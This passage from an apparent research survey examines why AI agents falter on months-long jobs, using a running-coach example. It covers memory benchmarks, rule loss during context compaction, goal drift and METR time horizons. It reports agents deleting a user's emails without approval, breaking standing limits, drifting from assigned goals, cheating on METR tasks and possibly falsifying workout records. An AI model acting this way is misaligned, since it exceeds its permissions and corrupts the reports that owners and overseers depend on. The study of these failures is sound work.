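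The number of steps explains much of the fall in overall success, as the geometric model predicts. But *LEAD* (2026), which also supplied its models with the solution strategy, found that errors cluster on a few hard steps, so adding one hard step may lower overall success more than adding twenty easy ones.

The evidence that length alone degrades performance is weaker, at least for large models over about 100 turns. The content of the extra text can matter a great deal. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the previously perfect count failed in all 20 runs, although the prompts never filled more than 60% of the context window. A shorter block, listing codes the model had already seen, disrupted the count even more. These results come from one small model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that no theory can yet predict how agents degrade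 over long tasks.

Experiments like these can identify causes because the researcher knows the right answer at every step and can change one thing at a time. That control also makes them unlike a job that lasts months. The dictionary in the running-total task stays the same from turn 1 to turn 100, whereas a runner's fitness, calendar and goals change. The remedies also may not work in a longer job. Deleting old turns removes an error from the running-total task, but if the running coach has saved "calf healed" in its persistent memory, it will read that error again at the start of the next session.

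## Experiments on memory, changing facts and lasting instructions

An agent's memory can fail when the agent saves a wrong note, doesn't save a fact, can't find a fact it saved or keeps one too long. The same failures can affect its instructions.

### The memory cycle

Information in an agent's memory passes through up to five steps: writing, summarising, retrieval, updating and deletion.

Suppose the runner mentions in week 10 that a calf is "a bit tight, probably nothing". If the coach doesn't write this down, the next session starts without that information and the plan doesn't account for a new injury. The coach can also write down too much, such as its own guess that the calf has healed.

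When the coach's saved information is summarised, a physiotherapist's advice to avoid hills until the calf stops hurting may become "avoid hills", with no end date, or be lost entirely.

The full record soon outgrows the context window, so the coach has to retrieve the relevant notes. Many systems use dense retrieval, which turns the query and every note into lists of numbers and picks the notes whose numbers are closest to the query's. A search for "Sunday long run" may return notes about long runs but miss the one about the calf injury. In week 20, a search for "calf" may return the note about the injury but not the one about the recovery, and the coach will then treat an old injury as current.

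When the runner starts training again in week 14, the coach should update its note. If it adds another note instead, its memory contains both "injured" and "running again", and its next plan depends on which one the search returns. The coach might also change too much, for example by overwriting the physiotherapist's limit on weekly distance after the runner writes once that the leg felt fine.

Deletion has the same two risks. A clean-up process might delete the note about the calf injury in week 18 because it looks outdated, even though the injury should still limit how fast the distance grows. Or it might delete the note but leave a summary that mentions the injury, which the coach will then find.

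If a fact has a 95% chance of getting through each of the first four steps, and the steps are independent, the coach ends up with the right fact only 81% of the time. (Memory that works perfectly can still reveal private facts or encourage sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.)

### Benchmarks of memory over many sessions

In most memory benchmarks, the system answers questions about a long conversation, and another language model usually grades the answers.

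LongMemEval (2024) has 500 questions, each with its own conversation history. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) describes it as testing whether a system can find a fact, combine information from several sessions, notice that a fact has changed, reason about time, and decline to answer when it should.

The shorter version, with about 115,000 tokens per history, is now close to solved. *MemStrata* (2026) reports 95% for the memory system of the same name, using a model that runs locally. The system gives the model 24,000 tokens of text, about 22% of each history. In the longer version, histories run to roughly 1.5 million tokens, so the same amount of text covers only 1.6%. On a sample of questions from this version, MemStrata got nine right that plain dense retrieval got wrong and six wrong that dense retrieval got right, a difference small enough that it could easily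 be chance.

MemStrata also scored 90.91% on LoCoMo, another benchmark from 2024. According to *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), LoCoMo's conversations are only about 10,000 tokens long, so current models can read them whole, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a system notices changed facts. A high score on LoCoMo is therefore no evidence that the coach would stop treating an old injury as current.

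*Beyond a Million Tokens* introduced BEAM, a harder benchmark that covers ten abilities, including handling contradictions, ordering events and following instructions. Some of its conversations are about health. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, which follows simulated people whose tastes and circumstances change. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) concentrates on preferences that users imply rather than state, and *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) builds its profiles from real social-media activity. *DynamicMem* (2026) gives the system records from a person's apps and tests it at five checkpoints, one per quarter.

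| Benchmark | Size | Length of each history |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 500 questions | About 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens |
| LoCoMo | 10 conversations, 1,540 questions | About 10,000 tokens |
| BEAM | 100 conversations, 2,000 questions | 128,000 to 10 million tokens |
| PersonaMem | 20 personas, about 6,000 queries | Up to 60 sessions |
| PersonaMem-v2 | Over 1,000 personas, 26,000 preferences | Varies |
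| PersonaMem-v3 | 200 people, over a million recorded actions | 30 days |
| DynamicMem | Five checkpoints per person | Over 2 million tokens on average |

A leading score on BEAM is hard to name because researchers use different parts of it and different graders. A more lenient grader would raise a score even if memory had not improved. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* uses 20 conversations of about 100,000 tokens, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. *SelfMem* (2026) uses GPT-5.4-mini and adds the model's earlier answers to later prompts, so one wrong answer may affect the next. *MemStrata* uses 300 questions about million-token conversations, graded by GPT-5.5, and discloses that its developers had used the other 400 in earlier experiments.

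Sellers of memory products produced little of this evidence directly, but they have influenced how researchers score results. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) grades LoCoMo answers with a prompt from Mem0, a company that sells memory software. A more common problem is that developers test their own systems, commercial or not, as in *MemStrata*, *SelfMem* and the paper that uses Mem0's prompt.

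### Recalling, replacing and acting

An AI coach that can answer "When did I hurt my calf?" may still get "Am I injured now?" wrong. It may also answer both correctly but schedule hill sprints while the user is still injured.

PersonaMem tests the first two abilities separately. Some queries require a fact that the user once shared, and others require the user's latest preference. DynamicMem tests change more strictly. At each checkpoint, a system must report the person's current state, such as their workout routine, and it gets credit only if it has replaced the old value. DynamicMem then tests whether the system can use that state to help the person. A system could pass the first test and fail the second, and an average of the two would hide this.

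Acting on a fact unprompted is harder still, and published tests of it seem scarce. A question about the calf identifies what to search for, but a request to plan an ordinary Tuesday doesn't mention the calf, so the coach has to suspect that an injury might matter before it searches for one. High scores on question-and-answer benchmarks therefore probably overstate how well an agent would use its memory in a continuing job. A suitable test would plant a fact in week 10, never mention it again, and check whether the plan for week 20 accounts for it.

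### What happens to instructions during compaction

Users and companies also give agents standing rules, such as never sending email outside the company. An agent may receive a rule months before it matters, and a summary designed to help the agent continue its current task may leave the rule out.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule, added routine work, compacted the history and then asked for something the rule prohibited. With the full history in view, none of the seven models broke the rule. After a single compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. Without any rule, they took the same action in 47% of runs.

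After compaction, the rate of rule-breaking ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Much of this difference came from the summaries. GLM broke the rules in 53% of runs when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, while DeepSeek broke them in only 13% when it worked from GLM's. A company may therefore gain little from choosing a careful model to act if a careless one writes the summaries.

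Compaction mostly weakened rules specific to one organisation, such as a $100 spending limit. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general norms that models tend to respect anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A personal agent depends heavily on specific rules because training doesn't teach a model about individual users' needs, such as a particular runner's need to avoid hills.

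Chen made compaction deliberately severe. With a 300-word limit for the summary, 88% of the rules survived, and with a 15-word limit, 23% did. Each model also had only 27 runs per condition. Rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a harness places before the conversation, survived completely, because the harness never compacted them. The rules at risk were those that arrived in a user's message, a memory entry or a tool's output. (An attacker who can add text to the agent's history can also make the loss of a rule more likely.)

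*The Missing Boundary* (2026) supports the same explanation. Agents stayed within their limits in every run where they had the full history or a summary that included the limits. When the summary omitted the limits, agents exceeded them in 87% of runs. The experiment measured the effect of omitting the limits, but not how often ordinary compaction omits them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured how often that happens. They first recreated a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. They asked their agent, which ran on the model gpt-oss-120b, to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to." It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but after compaction it deleted emails in 30 of them when the user sent a short message such as "continue". Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the instruction.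 The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing from the summary (37%) and in two of the 25 where it was included (8%).

In the larger experiment, the compaction methods kept an average of 17% of the constraints that the researchers had inserted. A method that kept only the five latest turns lost almost all of them. GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the type of history. Calling a constraint important, repeating it, or using a shorter history helped somewhat. In one set, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and then fell as the history grew.

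Some of these losses may have been reasonable. Wang and colleagues built one type of history from an average of 128 separate conversations, and a person summarising such a mixture might also drop an instruction from the first conversation. But similar losses occurred in long histories of a single research task, and in records of real programming work, no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints already in them.

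An agent that works for months will compact its history many times. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) compacted the configuration files of 20 real agents five times with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They prompted the model to keep every safety rule word for word, but only 53% of the rules remained after one round and 10% after five. If every round had lost the same share as the first, about 4% would have remained.

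"The patient is allergic to penicillin" prohibits the same thing as "never prescribe penicillin", but it is worded as a fact rather than a command. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini recognised constraints worded as facts only 62% of the time, but recognised direct commands every time. Most of what a runner tells the coach would be worded as fact, such as "my calf hurts", with no "never" or "must not" to mark it as a constraint.

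Agents may also become less likely to follow rules even when their history has not been compacted. Chen cites work by Gamage, who found that agents break prohibitions more often as a conversation gets longer. In Chen's own test, GLM never broke a visible rule, but the history was only 5,900 tokens, far shorter than months of messages.

### Goal drift

Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal during a long run, without an instruction to change it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. At each step, representing a quarter of a year, the agent received new prices and could buy or sell. No stock served both goals, so the purchases showed which goal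 the agent was following.

The agents then came under pressure from news articles about more successful competitors and from stakeholders' emails complaining about the fund's direction, but nobody told the agents to change their goal.

The drift score measures how much less an agent invests in stocks that serve its assigned goal when it is under pressure. It is the share of the available budget invested in those stocks in a run without pressure, minus the share in a run with pressure, or zero if the result is negative. For example, an agent that invests 80% of its budget in those stocks without pressure and 60% with pressure scores 0.2.

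When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits had scores from 0.51 to 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions had scores from 0.25 to 0.37. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. A more emphatic prompt, which told agents that their assigned goal was their only one and to ignore the other, significantly reduced drift for every model.

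In another version, agents were told to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then return to their own. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, though, it failed to sell some of the wrong stocks it already held. Across models, agents were more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy more of them.

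To find the cause of drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, and it mostly fell. When they kept the users' messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as models in the running-total task repeated their earlier errors. But most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

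Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading task with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored the portfolio at each step as 0.5 − 0.5(*A* − *M*)/*T*, where *A* is the money in stocks that serve the goal, *M* the money in stocks that don't, and *T* the total. Arike and colleagues' score for purchases accumulates over the whole test period, so an early mistake continues to count, whereas the newer score returns to zero when an agent corrects its portfolio.

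Every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure. Menon and colleagues then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had each newer model take over from there. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the right goal.

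This matters when an owner switches an agent to a new model but keeps it on the same task. If the new model reads a log in which the old one gradually stopped asking about pain, it may stop asking too. Testing the new model with an empty history would not detect the problem.

In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. An agent could make the same mistake when a runner switches from a marathon to a half-marathon, although most people would probably announce the change in a message rather than in the system prompt.

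Some of the measured drift may be misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini stopped drifting when the prompt specified that the budget included stocks it already held. Results also varied with the task. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered from inherited drift. The assigned goal there was to treat insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. An agent that drifted was therefore behaving more as a doctor should, so a low drift score shows only that an agent kept to its assigned goal, not that it used good judgement.

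An agent can drift from its goal without forgetting it. In the trading task, the goal stayed in the system prompt, which the model received at every step, and many drifting models could still state it correctly. Careless compaction, by contrast, removes the instruction from the context. Restoring the instruction helps distinguish the two problems. When Chen removed the rule from a summary, GLM broke it in 60% of runs, and when Chen restored it, violations fell to zero. If restoring an instruction doesn't change the behaviour, the agent has probably drifted.

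### Comparing the remedies

A longer context window postpones compaction, and in Chen's experiment no agent broke a rule while its context still held the full history. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, compacting a longer history lost more constraints. A longer window may therefore mean fewer compactions but greater losses each time, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger over months. A longer window also doesn't prevent inherited drift, since the context then contains even more of the earlier bad behaviour.

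Pinning keeps an instruction out of compaction and reinserts it word for word after each summary. In Chen's experiment, this used about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect constraints in a separate list and add them to each summary. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted notes by type and protected the safety rules.

| Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned rule (Chen) | Runs with a prohibited action | 30% | 0% |
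| Separate list of constraints (Wang and colleagues) | Correct choices between two actions | About 54% | 93–96% |
| Rule repeated once after compaction (Wang and colleagues) | Sessions with unapproved deletions | 30% | 13% |
| Notes sorted by type (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | Safety rules left after five rounds | 10% | 96% |
| Structured memory (*MemStrata*) | Correct answers about long histories | 176 | 179 |

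Pinning has the best evidence, and agents using it still completed 99% of the permitted actions in a separate test. However, the people who proposed each of these remedies also tested it. Zerhoudi and colleagues' comparison particularly favours their own method, because it counts the rules that their classifier labelled, which are the rules the method protects. Their method also kept only 80% of rules when it cut the text to a tenth of its length in one step. The 96% is therefore hard to explain if each of the five rounds halved the text again, which would leave about 3% of it.

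Structured memory did better than dense retrieval in their test of finding the rules relevant to a request. By always including rules in its results, it returned 96% of the relevant ones within the first 20 results, compared with 67% for dense retrieval. Within the first 50 results, the figures were 100% and 91%.

An agent can periodically re-read its goal with little extra compute, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Repeating the instruction once after compaction cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions by more than half, but 13 of 100 still had them. More frequent reminders corrected the count in Serval's experiment. Inherited drift seems harder to correct this way, because the models in the trading task already received their goal at every step.

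Pinning also makes an instruction harder to change. If the coach pins "no running" in week 10, the rule will survive every compaction and may still be there in week 20. Wang and colleagues define a constraint as lasting until someone revises or revokes it, or until its scope ends, but the extractor they describe only adds constraints to its list. The coach would need to store an end date or a condition with each restriction, and ask the runner whether it still applies when that date arrives.

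## Measuring long tasks, and why months-long ones resist testing

Controlled experiments help explain why agents fail, but they don't measure how much work an agent can do. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure that. It has very little evidence to draw on once tasks reach about two working days, which is far shorter than a job that lasts months.

### From human times to a horizon

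METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that three people finish in two, four and eight hours counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

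An agent's six attempts at each task come to about 1,000 runs. Software and human reviewers search these for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. METR then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of *t*, this is a logistic curve, the S-shape mentioned earlier.

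Claude Opus 4.5's first published horizons for 50% and 80% success imply a *b* of about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by 1.5. The chance of success is 40% at twice the 50% horizon and 31% at four times.

Extending the curve to a month of skilled work, or about 160 hours, gives Opus 4.5 an 11% chance of success. Assuming a constant hazard with the same 50% horizon gives a chance of about one in ten billion. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so its data can't show which estimate is more accurate.

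The human times are also for people who are new to the work. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers, and expects that someone who knew the project would be faster. The natural comparison for an agent that has done a job for five months is a colleague with five months' experience in it, but a time horizon doesn't provide that comparison.

### Longer tasks and harder judgments

To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of them. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

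On the enlarged suite, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with a much wider interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of where its limit was. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

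The growth rate depends on the period and the tasks. METR found that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old task suite and 131 days on the new one. For those released since 2024, it was 89 days on the new suite. Switching suites cut one GPT-4 version's horizon by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

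In November 2026 METR published results from a newer suite, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). TH2 has tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot, close to METR's 131 days.

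Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. In one, they designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, though that result doesn't show how close any came. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A likely reason is that developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and works best when software can check those results immediately, as it can for code and mathematics. It is harder to apply to a choice of research direction, which may take a year to prove right or wrong. Much of the running coach's work is also slow to judge. Software can check that a schedule has five runs, but people may still disagree in week 26 about whether the runner should have rested in week 11.

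### Disputes about the number

The time a task takes humans is a convenient measure of its difficulty, but Fithian argued in October 2026 that difficulty doesn't rise evenly with time. Suppose that, for AI agents, difficulty increases much more between one-hour and two-hour tasks than between eight-hour and 16-hour tasks. A model that improves at a steady pace would then cross the second gap much faster than the first, and the growth of its horizon would seem to accelerate. Researchers can't distinguish this from faster progress using the doubling time alone.

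The human times are also uncertain, but METR treats each one as exact, even if it rests on a few attempts or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data with this uncertainty included, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. For example, if two people finish in four and six hours and a third gives up after ten, averaging only the two successes makes the task look easier than it was. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

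The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, as one would expect if the error affected all tasks alike. If every human time were half its true value, correcting the times would turn horizons of one, two and four hours into two, four and eight, which still double at the same rate.

An error that grows with task length would distort the estimated growth rate. METR may have had its strongest people time its hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look too short relative to the easy ones. METR would then have underestimated recent models' horizons the most, and true growth would be faster than the published rate. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. The reanalysis is one person's blog post, and AI wrote almost all of its code, so it needs checking, but its data and method are open.

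How cheating is scored can matter far more than any of these corrections. METR's estimate of one model's 50% horizon was either 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. The estimate can vary this much because so few tasks determine the top of the scale. If a model cheats on several of the longest tasks and those runs count as successes, few failures are left to lower the curve.

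This problem also affects anyone who hires an agent. An owner who sees only the outcome may count it as a success when a reviewer with the full log would call it cheating. If the running coach is judged by completed workouts, it could improve its record by marking missed runs as rest days.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues more broadly that the tasks are contrived and that the people who timed them are a small, biased sample. METR itself had already listed most of the ways the tasks differ from real work. Software scores every task, no task involves another autonomous agent, resources are rarely tight, and a single mistake has severe consequences in only a few tasks. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders assess the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

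Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That is probably too harsh, because later models plainly do better on the same tasks. But the objection has real force for work that lasts months, because METR's tasks mostly leave out the kinds of things a coach has to deal with, such as a runner who changes their mind, a physiotherapist who disagrees or an injury that can't be undone. Success rates are also lower in companies' own work. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of its research tasks of two to four hours.

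Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% threshold because few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. He would like to see 95% or 99%. Even an 80% threshold shortens the horizon considerably. Claude Mythos Preview's was about four hours at 80%, compared with at least 16 at 50%, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR answers that a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. In a hundred runs, a faulty scoring script that rejects one correct answer would lower a perfect score to 99%.

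### Obstacles to a six-month test

Current tests are short compared with the jobs companies now sell agents for. The running coach's assignment lasts 182 days, while runs in EdgeBench, a benchmark for long agent work, last 12 hours. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to it for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model faster.

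A test of months-long tasks would first need people to do them. Few skilled professionals will spend half a year on an artificial project, and those who agree may not be typical. Some would also drop out, probably the ones who found the task hardest, so the remaining people's times would make it look easier than it was.

Testing months-long tasks would also be expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. If each task took six months of full-time work, or about 1,040 hours, the same plan would need 104,000 hours. At $150 an hour, the human attempts alone would cost $15.6 million.

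Past projects offer a cheaper comparison. METR has used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

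METR then let six models work on the same problem, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. Estimates of the horizon ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR found that the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise.

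This approach measures how much an agent achieved as well as whether it passed, which suits long projects. But it depends on a rough estimate of past human effort, most of which went into ideas that didn't work and left little trace. It also needs a result that someone can measure as precisely as training speed, which is much harder when the goal is something like keeping a calf healthy.

#### Few runs

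METR needs one to two weeks to test a model on its present suite. Running 50 six-month tasks six times each would take 150 years of agent time. Companies can run agents in parallel, and an agent may finish six months of human programming in a few days. But nobody can speed up a task that requires waiting, such as coaching someone while a calf injury heals.

A few successful runs are also weak evidence of reliability. If an agent succeeds in all six attempts, its true success rate could still be as low as 61% at the usual 95% confidence level, because an agent with that rate would succeed six times in a row about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

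Supporting a stronger claim, such as a serious-failure rate below 1% a month, takes far more testing time. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no serious failure in *n* independent agent-months would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 300 agent-months. The test would then require, for example, 50 agents to run for six months each without a serious failure. With one failure, the test would need about 470 agent-months, and with two, about 630. Even at a rate of 1% a month, an agent has a 6% chance of at least one serious failure in six months.

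Running 300 agents for one month is equivalent to running 50 agents for six months only if the hazard is constant. The shorter test would miss any problem that takes more than a month to develop, such as a memory that fills with outdated notes. The 50-agent test has a milder form of the same weakness, because it includes only 50 examples of a sixth month. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in the sixth month is below 1%, a company would need about 300 agents to reach the end of that month without a failure in it, which requires about 1,800 agent-months of testing.

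Copies of one model are also not fully independent. If a change to a popular calendar service makes the agent misread every date, all 300 copies may fail on the same morning. On other days they might all succeed because the services they share are working. A test needs varied users, tools and starting dates, or 300 agent-months may provide much less information than 300 independent ones would.

#### Unclear credit

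At the end of a long job, it is often unclear how much of the result is due to the agent. A runner may finish a race in good health because the agent coaching them planned well, because the physiotherapist overruled it, or because the weather was mild. It is just as easy to blame the agent for a failure it didn't cause, such as an injury from tripping on a kerb.

Only a comparison group can separate these influences, and it has to be large. Suppose 30% of runners get hurt on an ordinary plan and the coach reduces this to 20%. A trial would need nearly 300 runners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional significance level. A study of 200 runners could document the coach's mistakes in detail but would probably be too small to show whether the coach prevents injuries.

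Judging individual decisions needs fewer runners. Physiotherapists could assess each change to the plan using only what the coach knew that day, so that later luck doesn't affect the grade. But they won't always agree, and reading hundreds of decisions per runner takes a long time. They would also miss slow errors, where each decision looks sensible but the weekly distance creeps up for two months.

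#### Changing surroundings

In half a year, websites can change their layout, a shop can close and the user can move house. A benchmark can freeze its surroundings so that every agent faces the same events, but this leaves out the changes that make a long job difficult. A live test includes those changes, so nobody can repeat it. If one agent ran from January to June and another from July to December, their results might differ because of the season.

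One compromise is to record the events of a live job and replay them for other agents. This works for heart-rate readings from a watch. It fails as soon as an agent acts differently from the original one, because the recording doesn't contain, for example, a runner's reply to a question the first agent never asked.

#### Models that change before the test ends

If horizons double every four months, they almost triple during a six-month test. At METR's estimated doubling time of 89 days, they would roughly quadruple. By the time a careful study of an agent appears, its developer will probably have replaced the model and perhaps much of the harness.

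Researchers can keep the old model throughout the study, which makes the results easier to interpret, but they then describe a product that customers no longer use. They can also let the agent upgrade as a real one would. The study then describes the service fairly, but if failures become rarer in month four, researchers can't tell whether the agent learned from experience or received a better model. A third option is to run both versions side by side, at twice the cost.

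A study of an older model could still show how often users catch errors or how quickly notes go out of date, and some of this probably changes more slowly than the models do. But a company can't assume that a new model will be safe because the old one ran safely for six months, particularly since the new model can copy bad habits from the old one's log.

### The same task three times

Repeating short tasks is much cheaper, and it shows how much an agent's results vary between runs, which a single success rate hides. ShellBench, released in November 2026, tests agents on personal chores in an environment with emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing messages. Its makers include the foundation behind OpenClaw, the software companies Hugging Face and Red Hat, and the University of California, Berkeley. They drew on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents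 and ran each task three times under identical conditions, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 62.5% of single attempts. It completed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts (often called pass@3), but only 48.8% all three times (pass^3). Pass@3 is the relevant measure if a person will look at three drafts and choose the best, while pass^3 is closer to what matters for an agent that acts while its owner is asleep.

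If the three attempts were independent, Astra would complete only about 24% of tasks every time (0.625³) and about 95% at least once. The published figures are enough to work out the whole distribution:

| Successes in three attempts | Astra on ShellBench | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 48.8% of tasks | 24.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |

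Failures therefore cluster by task, as they did in METR's repeated runs. Another attempt at the same task succeeds about 23% of the time after one failure and about 86% of the time after one success.

This is partly good news for an owner, who will soon notice if an agent reliably fails at expense claims and stop assigning them. Tasks with mixed results are more dangerous, because a success in the first week gives false confidence. Three attempts are also too few to certify an agent for a weekly chore. An agent with a true success rate of 90% will pass all three attempts 73% of the time, but it has only a 6% chance of doing the chore for 26 weeks without an error.

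Across all models, 15.7% of attempts broke at least one safety requirement. Even among attempts that otherwise produced the right result, about 10% did so. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or wrong bill payments 40.3% of the time. In another, which involved notes about handing over a laptop, they failed to spot and conceal a confidential bank token in 18.6% of attempts.

In the worst reported result, agents failed in 79.5% of cases to account for a parent having to pick up a child from school. Like the calf injury in the running plan, the pickup matters to the request without being part of it. The result suggests that agents are still poor at noticing such facts, even when the stakes are obvious to a person.

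Scores generally depended more on the model than on the harness, but the harness mattered more for stronger models. Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. One of Meta's models scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. ShellBench did not test Dots, Duet or Muse in their makers' own harnesses, so its scores may not reflect how well those products perform.

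### More than a success rate

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total. A consistent agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. A robust agent copes with small changes, such as a reworded request or a tool error. A predictable agent's confidence matches its results. They score the fourth dimension, safety, separately.

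An agent can do well on one dimension of reliability and badly on another. A running coach that always adds too much distance after an injury is consistent but wrong. If it plans well but fails when the watch's app renames "pace" to "speed", it lacks robustness. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had gained much more in capability than in reliability, so a rising success rate is a poor substitute for measuring each dimension separately.

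Predictability may matter most in a long job, because it lets the owner know when to step in. Suppose two AI running coaches each make ten bad decisions in six months. If one expresses doubt before nine of the ten, and seldom otherwise, its runner can prevent most of the damage by answering a few questions. If the other gives no useful warning, its runner would have to check every decision.

These qualities can change as an agent's memory grows, and a test on a fresh agent wouldn't detect the change. Evaluators could copy a working agent each month, including its notes and history, and give the copy the same short set of tasks with its outgoing messages blocked. If the model and harness had stayed the same, a fall in the scores would show that the accumulated record was doing harm. Each test would take hours instead of months and wouldn't affect the runner's actual plan.

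## Simulated businesses and societies

Waiting is the biggest obstacle to a six-month test. In a simulation, a program decides when the next day begins, so half a year can pass in an afternoon. Researchers can also repeat the six months as often as they like and start every agent from the same position.

### How a year fits into a few hours

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 fee every day and goes bankrupt if it can't pay the fee ten days in a row.

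Each simulated morning, the agent learns what customers bought and whether it has new email. It can then search the web for products, write to wholesalers or check its stock. A second agent acts as an on-site worker who fills the machine, collects cash and sets prices. Each tool use advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning, so nights and quiet days take almost no computing time. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time, and the longest covered 222 simulated days.

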